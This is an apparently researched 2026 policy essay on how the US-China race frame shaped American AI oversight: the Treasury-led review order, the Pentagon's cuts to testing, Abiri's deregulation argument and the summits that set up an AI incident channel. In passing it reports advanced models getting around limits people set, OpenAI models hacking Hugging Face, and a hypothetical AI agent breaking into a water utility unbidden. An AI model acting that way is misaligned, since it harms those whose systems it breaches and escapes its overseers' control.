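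- **Dislike of regulation.** A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".
- **Turf.** A source in the technology industry asked why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding security flaws. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had also been arguing over who should test models.
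- **Attendance.** Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not make it to the ceremony.

Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, relays a Politico account that Sacks told Trump he feared the voluntary review would work like a licence and slow down releases, and that a later administration would make it compulsory. Someone could hold both objections even if China had no AI companies. Kahn adds that Sacks does believe in a potentially existential race with China, so he may have seen his concerns about regulation and about China as one.

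The companies were divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they supported the review, though both compete directly with Chinese developers. Trump's supporters were divided too. That week more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter urging him to require tests and government approval before release.

On 2 June Trump privately signed a new version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with officials. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

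BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found only two notable differences between the signed order and the May draft. The review shrank from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a formal role. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vice President Vance's lawyer, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, because Trump signed "practically the same document".

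Trump signed on 2 June, when he still had a lead over China to protect, which suggests that the China argument was not a decisive objection to government review. It plausibly contributed to the 12-day delay and to the loss of 60 days of review, but the lobbying explains both at least as well. The shorter window matters because testers may need more than a month to find a model's dangerous abilities.

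Later proposals for federal oversight fared worse. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described a draft order for a body through which frontier AI companies would regulate themselves. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that in September some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that by early October Trump had instead announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six big technology companies.

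### "Imperfect alignment" at the Pentagon

The arms race frame has most clearly affected testing inside the armed forces. In a 9 January 2026 strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI much faster. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the danger of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment".

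AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system reliably does what its developers or users intend. Hegseth didn't define the word, and he could also have meant agreement between offices, since the memo was about bureaucracy. Either way, he was telling staff to field AI systems before they had settled all their doubts.

In the instructions that followed, Hegseth put "test and evaluation and certification" on a list of blockers to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring. He told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new board could waive any requirement not set by law. The armed forces were to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves in a military system.

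Hegseth repeated the message that month at a SpaceX site in Texas. He contrasted America's "peacetime science fair" with its potential adversaries' "wartime arms race", and said his department would now treat barriers such as testing as "operational risks" (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*).

The arms race frame fits this policy closely, but that doesn't prove the frame came first. Hegseth was already trying to speed up the purchase of every kind of weapon, and in the same speech he complained about committees, contractors and decade-long projects that had nothing to do with AI. He would probably have cut AI testing requirements anyway, with a different justification. The frame gave him a reason that subordinates would find hard to dispute, because an officer who asks for another month of tests seems to be helping the enemy.

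There is a military case for his position. A commander whose drones are slower than the enemy's may lose people while waiting for a more reliable version. But soldiers also die when their own weapons fail, and the engineers at Sandia had argued for decades that a weapon could be both safe and usable.

Five months later the White House partly reversed the policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that a presidential memorandum of 6 June requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies. The memorandum also repeats the call to remove unnecessary barriers, so officials could still argue about which tests are necessary. Klare attributes the change partly to Mythos and to evidence of advanced models getting around limits people had set. The rivalry with China had not eased, but officials had seen more of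 what the technology could do. People at NASA had similarly changed their minds after a spacecraft burned.

### Using China to argue for testing

The race frame can also support safety rules. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a plan for Congress to regulate AI and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead" and set the rules. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden called for safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead. Anthropic, in the same submission to the White House that warned about Chinese AI, asked the government to build the capacity to assess any powerful model quickly.

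In autumn 2026 two Democratic senators, Mark Warner of Virginia and John Hickenlooper of Colorado, argued both for safety rules and for competing with China. People who take this position usually say that foreign customers and governments will prefer products they can trust, or that whoever writes the first workable rules will influence everyone else's. There is little direct evidence for either claim in the case of AI, and a country might also win customers by charging less.

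The June order suggests a stronger argument, that having China close behind is a reason to review American models before release. Trump had used the American lead as a reason against such a review. Michael Sulmeyer, a former defence official quoted by Klare, warned that Beijing might be closer to having its own Mythos "than many U.S. policymakers hope". If so, American hospitals and power companies need to fix their software before a Chinese model finds the flaws. American companies give them time to do that when they offer the government and selected partners early access.

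By early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. The details below come from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Proposal | Status and sponsor | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
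| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for some harms, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

The MONITOR Act is the most exposed to the China argument, because a company would have to wait for permission, and opponents will ask how long that takes. Testing under the SAFE AI Act might delay a release less, because evaluators already working inside a company could do much of it while the company is still developing the model. But a supporter of racing would regard the act's power to limit the growth of capabilities as agreeing to lose, unless China accepted a similar limit. Most of the draft's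 measures would also take 18 months to start, which is a long time in AI by either side's standards.

### The case against giving up rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* is the fullest attempt to answer the China argument on its own terms. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that America and China are competing and that national security matters. He then argues that dropping safety rules would make a country more secure only if three things were true.

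One claim in the China argument is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too fast for that, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This shows that Chinese developers were catching up, but test scores are a rough measure of a lead. Two models can score almost equally on a test that is easy for both and still differ a great deal on harder work.

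For the China argument to hold, deregulation must also speed up innovation by a useful amount. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". He acknowledges that much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation. That research generally finds small effects on competitiveness. But carmakers have years to adapt to an emissions standard, while AI developers release new models every few months, so a short delay could matter more to them.

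Finally, the gain from speed must outweigh the new dangers. Abiri thinks it would not. He expects weaker oversight to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier to build after that. In the long term, he fears countries would rush to deploy AGI they can't control. Some of these dangers do not depend on which country is ahead, since an American model that helps a terrorist make a virus threatens Americans and Chinese alike.

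The title comes from what happens when both countries reason the same way. Each drops safety rules to gain speed and sees the other's decision as proof that it had to, much as rivals in a security dilemma build up weapons in response to each other. Because both speed up, neither gains a lead, and both face more dangerous technology.

Abiri's evidence for the Chinese half of the argument is mixed. In 2023 China's regulators published draft rules for services like ChatGPT, then dropped requirements for general licensing and accurate output. Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous". But China kept its security assessments, its registration of algorithms and its strict controls on political content. Together these require more of developers before a public launch than American federal law does. Competition with the United States may not be the only reason the regulators softened the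 draft. They may also have wanted to help the economy, or recognized that no company could guarantee accuracy. Abiri notes that Beijing's internal debates are hard to see and that the evidence is circumstantial.

### What a rule can cost the leader

The best reply to Abiri is that a country that regulates alone can lose a lead worth having. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who has advised a Democratic-led Senate committee on AI, called testing before release a reasonable idea. But she told Binkley and O'Brien that it could come at a "very large cost to innovation and speed of development" if reviews took too long.

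Abiri's own evidence supports this reply. A narrow gap makes racing less likely to produce lasting dominance, but it also means that each month of delay uses up a larger share of the lead. A three-month review would hardly matter to a leader ten years ahead, but it could use up half of a six-month lead, and a 30-day review could use up a sixth.

That calculation assumes that a company stops work during a review, which it normally would not. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and must hold each one for 30 days before release. While officials test one model, the developer's researchers carry on with the next and can use the finished one to help them. Every release comes a month late, but the delays do not add up, so after ten models the company is still only a month behind. It loses a month of sales and user feedback, but little or no research time.

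Who a review hurts also depends on what winning means. If the aim is military supremacy, a review like the one in the June order does almost no harm, since the government gets the model before anyone else outside the company. If the aim is market share, the delay does some harm, because customers may buy a rival's product in the meantime. A review without a deadline would be worse for either aim, since companies couldn't plan around it and officials could hold a model back indefinitely.

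The China argument is much stronger against rules that slow down research than against rules that require testing. In September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, Trump insisted that America must keep its lead, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). If American companies slowed their research and Chinese ones did not, America's lead would shrink for as long as the slowdown lasted. But most of the rules that opponents have fought by pointing to China would only have made companies test a finished model, report a result or publish a plan. Someone who worries about the lead has good reason to demand short deadlines for such rules, but much less reason to oppose them altogether.

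## The US-China talks on AI in 2026

Opponents of AI safety rules often argue that America shouldn't restrain itself when nothing binds China. In 2026 the two governments began to discuss the risks of AI, and their presidents announced several agreements. They did this while both countries kept competing and American officials kept talking about winning, so describing AI as a race doesn't appear to rule out cooperation.

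### Three summits

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first trip to China by an American president in nine years. The run-up was hostile. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists new American sanctions on Chinese firms and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) still thought the meeting had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. American specialists were more guarded, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

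In September, just before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Officials from both countries had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, though China's commerce ministry called the New York talks their first dialogue on AI. Biden and Xi had also agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

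Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The presidents met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a further agreement, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

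### What each government says was agreed

The American account of September comes from a White House fact sheet quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese account comes from a list published by the state news agency Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American account of November comes from interviews with Trump and Bessent, and the Chinese account from a Xinhua report republished by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.

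| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next in November | What it will try to produce |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident |
| Name of the technology | Both will say "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice | Nothing, since China still says "AI" |
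| Guardrails | Both want at least a minimum | Not mentioned | What the minimum is |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | Not mentioned | What "involved" means |

The September accounts match closely apart from the name, but the November accounts differ. In the Chinese version, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump called for cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. That version has nothing about guardrails or the armed forces.

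The agreements Trump and Bessent described may still be real. Official summaries of an hour's conversation leave a lot out, and a promise about military decisions would fit Xi's remark about human control. But a promise that only one government has announced is weak, because the other can later deny making it.

Bessent also gave two versions of the military promise. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If an officer launched a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, the first version would require a person to take part in choosing each target, while the second might require only the officer's order to launch. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the promise will work.

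### Whether anyone could check

None of these agreements is a treaty, and neither government has described any penalty for breaking them. Each country can see whether the dialogue meets and whether someone answers the incident channel, but the promises made in Shenzhen are much harder to check. During the Cold War, governments could count missile silos in satellite images, but such images can't show whether a person approved a strike. An army could also show inspectors a system that waits for human approval, then change the software the next day.

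The incident channel could be useful even without inspections. If an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese water utility without being told to, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might retaliate. A quick message explaining what had happened and how to stop the agent could prevent retaliation.

Chinese officials would want evidence, such as the agent's logs, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The company might prefer to keep those logs secret. The American government would also have to know about the incident before it could send the message. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but Congress has passed no equivalent, so American officials might learn of the break-in from China.

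*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. The day before the September summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the UN Security Council that governments begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and then build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts instead, probably because an alert channel requires neither of them to give anything up.

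The US and Chinese armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but it could matter more if an AI system caused a military accident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because the groups could keep disputes from escalating.

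### What did not change

On the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) calls this the first time the leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

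Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it, which is consistent with his endorsement if the guardrails are very limited.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips.

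American officials also continued to talk about their country's lead in AI. When he announced the military promise in an interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between the promise and this goal, because keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition".

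Race talk did not prevent the two governments from negotiating, but it may have limited what they could agree on. Nothing on either government's list would slow the development of AI, require a safety test or reveal a technical secret, so a country trying to win a race could accept all of it. But Trump and Kratsios objected mainly to regulation and to control by international bodies. They would probably have raised those objections even if China had no AI industry, so the race frame can't fully explain why the agreements contain so little.

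### How China describes its aims

Chinese official accounts of the talks cover AI's risks, its benefits and human control of it, but don't call it a race. They place the talks within a relationship of "strategic stability", a term nuclear strategists use for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first. Xi applies the term to relations with the United States in general, not to AI specifically, but it comes from arms control.

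Race language appears elsewhere in China. The government's 2017 plan set a target for world leadership, and one DeepSeek researcher has written of a "cruel arms race" between developers. The American idea of a finish line seems less common. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Transformer that Americans have a heroic story in which one laboratory reaches AGI and humanity enters a new era, and that he doesn't see this in most Chinese discussion. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool.

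The AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI strategy, fits that description. It resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015, which aimed to spread internet technology through the economy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the approach suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data but fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, China's aims partly reflect its shortage of chips and capital, and they could change if it obtained more chips.

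China is also competing to write the rules for AI. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as criticism of American chip controls. Cooperative language can serve China's interests much as race language serves American companies.

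The claim that race talk has weakened Chinese supporters of safety rules is plausible, but it rests on a single remark about the AI Action Plan's opening, which Samm Sacks heard from a participant in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The participant did not name anyone who changed their mind or any rule that failed as a result.

Fourteen months later, Xi publicly called for human control of AI while at the White House, so American wording had not made the subject impossible to raise in China. The participant may still be right, because a leader can endorse human control in general without accepting any particular rule, and supporters of guardrails might have achieved more if the Action Plan had begun differently.

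### Why the two governments talked

A series of incidents involving AI agents gave both governments a reason to want a warning system. That summer OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his staff's requests for help defending the company. The staff used an open Chinese model instead.

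The hack can explain why the September agreement included an incident channel, but not why the governments began talking. Transformer had already reported that they were considering official discussions led by Bessent, and AI was on the agenda in Beijing in May. Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking skills had alarmed American officials in the spring, is more likely to have prompted the talks, though neither government has said so.

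Fear of losing control of AI is harder to assess. Xi mentioned human control in both Washington and Shenzhen, but he could do so without giving anything up. Trump showed no sign of fear in his posts. Bessent may have been more worried, since the United States proposed the notification system. But a government can want warning of a dangerous accident without expecting AI to escape human control altogether.

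Trade partly explains the form of the talks. Bessent handled both trade and AI, and the AI dialogue was seventh on a Chinese list of eight outcomes. AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Leaders who want results to announce can easily add a promise to talk. But there is no sign that either side traded a concession on AI for one on tariffs. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and by November the controls were stricter.

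The leaders' relationship probably explains the timing of the talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a hug and a welcome at the airport, which Xi had not given any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". They had planned four meetings for the year, and each gave officials a deadline.

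The summits and trade talks therefore best explain the timing of the September and November agreements, while the incidents best explain why one agreement dealt with incidents. Supporters of firmness could add that chip controls gave China a reason to negotiate. China's request to loosen the controls fits that view, but China may also have wanted talks for other reasons and used them to ask for chips.

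### The case for permanent talks

On 5 November Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia, called for a lasting dialogue with China. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*).

His argument holds even if the two countries distrust each other and keep racing, because rivals can both want to avoid an accident that harms them both. It also gives a good reason to make the talks permanent, since talks that depend on a friendship between two presidents could end when either leaves office or when the next trade dispute begins. Officials who meet regularly would know whom to call in an emergency and whether to believe the answer.

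The two governments share an interest in preventing AI agents that nobody controls, but each may still want agents that hack the other on command. Bessent already says that attackers are using Chinese models in cyberattacks. A dialogue about rogue agents could succeed completely without addressing deliberate attacks.

### The case against talking

Critics worry that China will use talks to catch up. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded after the May summit that Beijing seemed to be "buying more time and strategic space" and hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls. On this view, the danger is that Washington might put off measures such as chip restrictions to keep the talks going, and the delay could help Chinese developers far more than anything they might learn in a meeting about risks.

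In November, by contrast, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules just before the summit, and Xi met Trump anyway. This is only one case, and American officials may have postponed other measures that nobody has reported. The fourth meeting, planned for mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, will be another test, because the two sides still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

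Others fear that China will set the terms. Before the talks began, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States "set the global standard". When Senator Bernie Sanders discussed cooperation alongside two Chinese scientists, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, accused lawmakers like him of falling for Chinese propaganda. But Bessent still went on to lead the talks, and refusing to talk would not stop China from promoting its own standards through its new organisation.

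A better objection is that a promise without inspection constrains the more open country more. If American commanders let AI launch a major attack on its own, journalists or members of Congress might well expose them, while Chinese commanders would face much less risk of exposure. This is a strong reason to be wary of relying on the military promise, but it hardly applies to the incident channel, since an American official loses nothing by reading a warning from Beijing.

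### One agreement under two names

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The US and Chinese governments had by then published the same agreement under different names, so comparing the two versions can show what the change of term altered.

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the choice, but did not say that China would follow it. The Chinese-language version of the agreement, quoted by the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026), uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. In Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, Xi discusses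 "artificial intelligence" and Trump discusses "super intelligence" at the same meeting.

The name made no visible difference to what the countries promised. Both versions describe a dialogue about risks and benefits, a meeting in or by November and a channel for incidents. The American government did not become more willing to regulate or to sell chips after adopting the new term. The clearest effect was on the White House website, where a menu listed "Lead the World in AI" as a priority in late September. On the page for The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), published on 19 November, the menu reads "Lead the World in SI", although it still links to a site called AI.Gov.

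The comparison covers only governments. No one appears to have tested whether "super intelligence" makes ordinary people more hopeful or more afraid than "artificial intelligence" does.

The White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, which has made American statements harder to interpret because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans. When Trump said that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and wanted minimum guardrails, he could have meant today's chatbots and agents or machines that don't yet exist. The scope of the incident channel is unclear for the same reason. If American officials took "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense, the channel might not cover a break-in by an ordinary AI agent, although it seems designed for that kind of accident. China's version says "AI incidents", which would include such a break-in.
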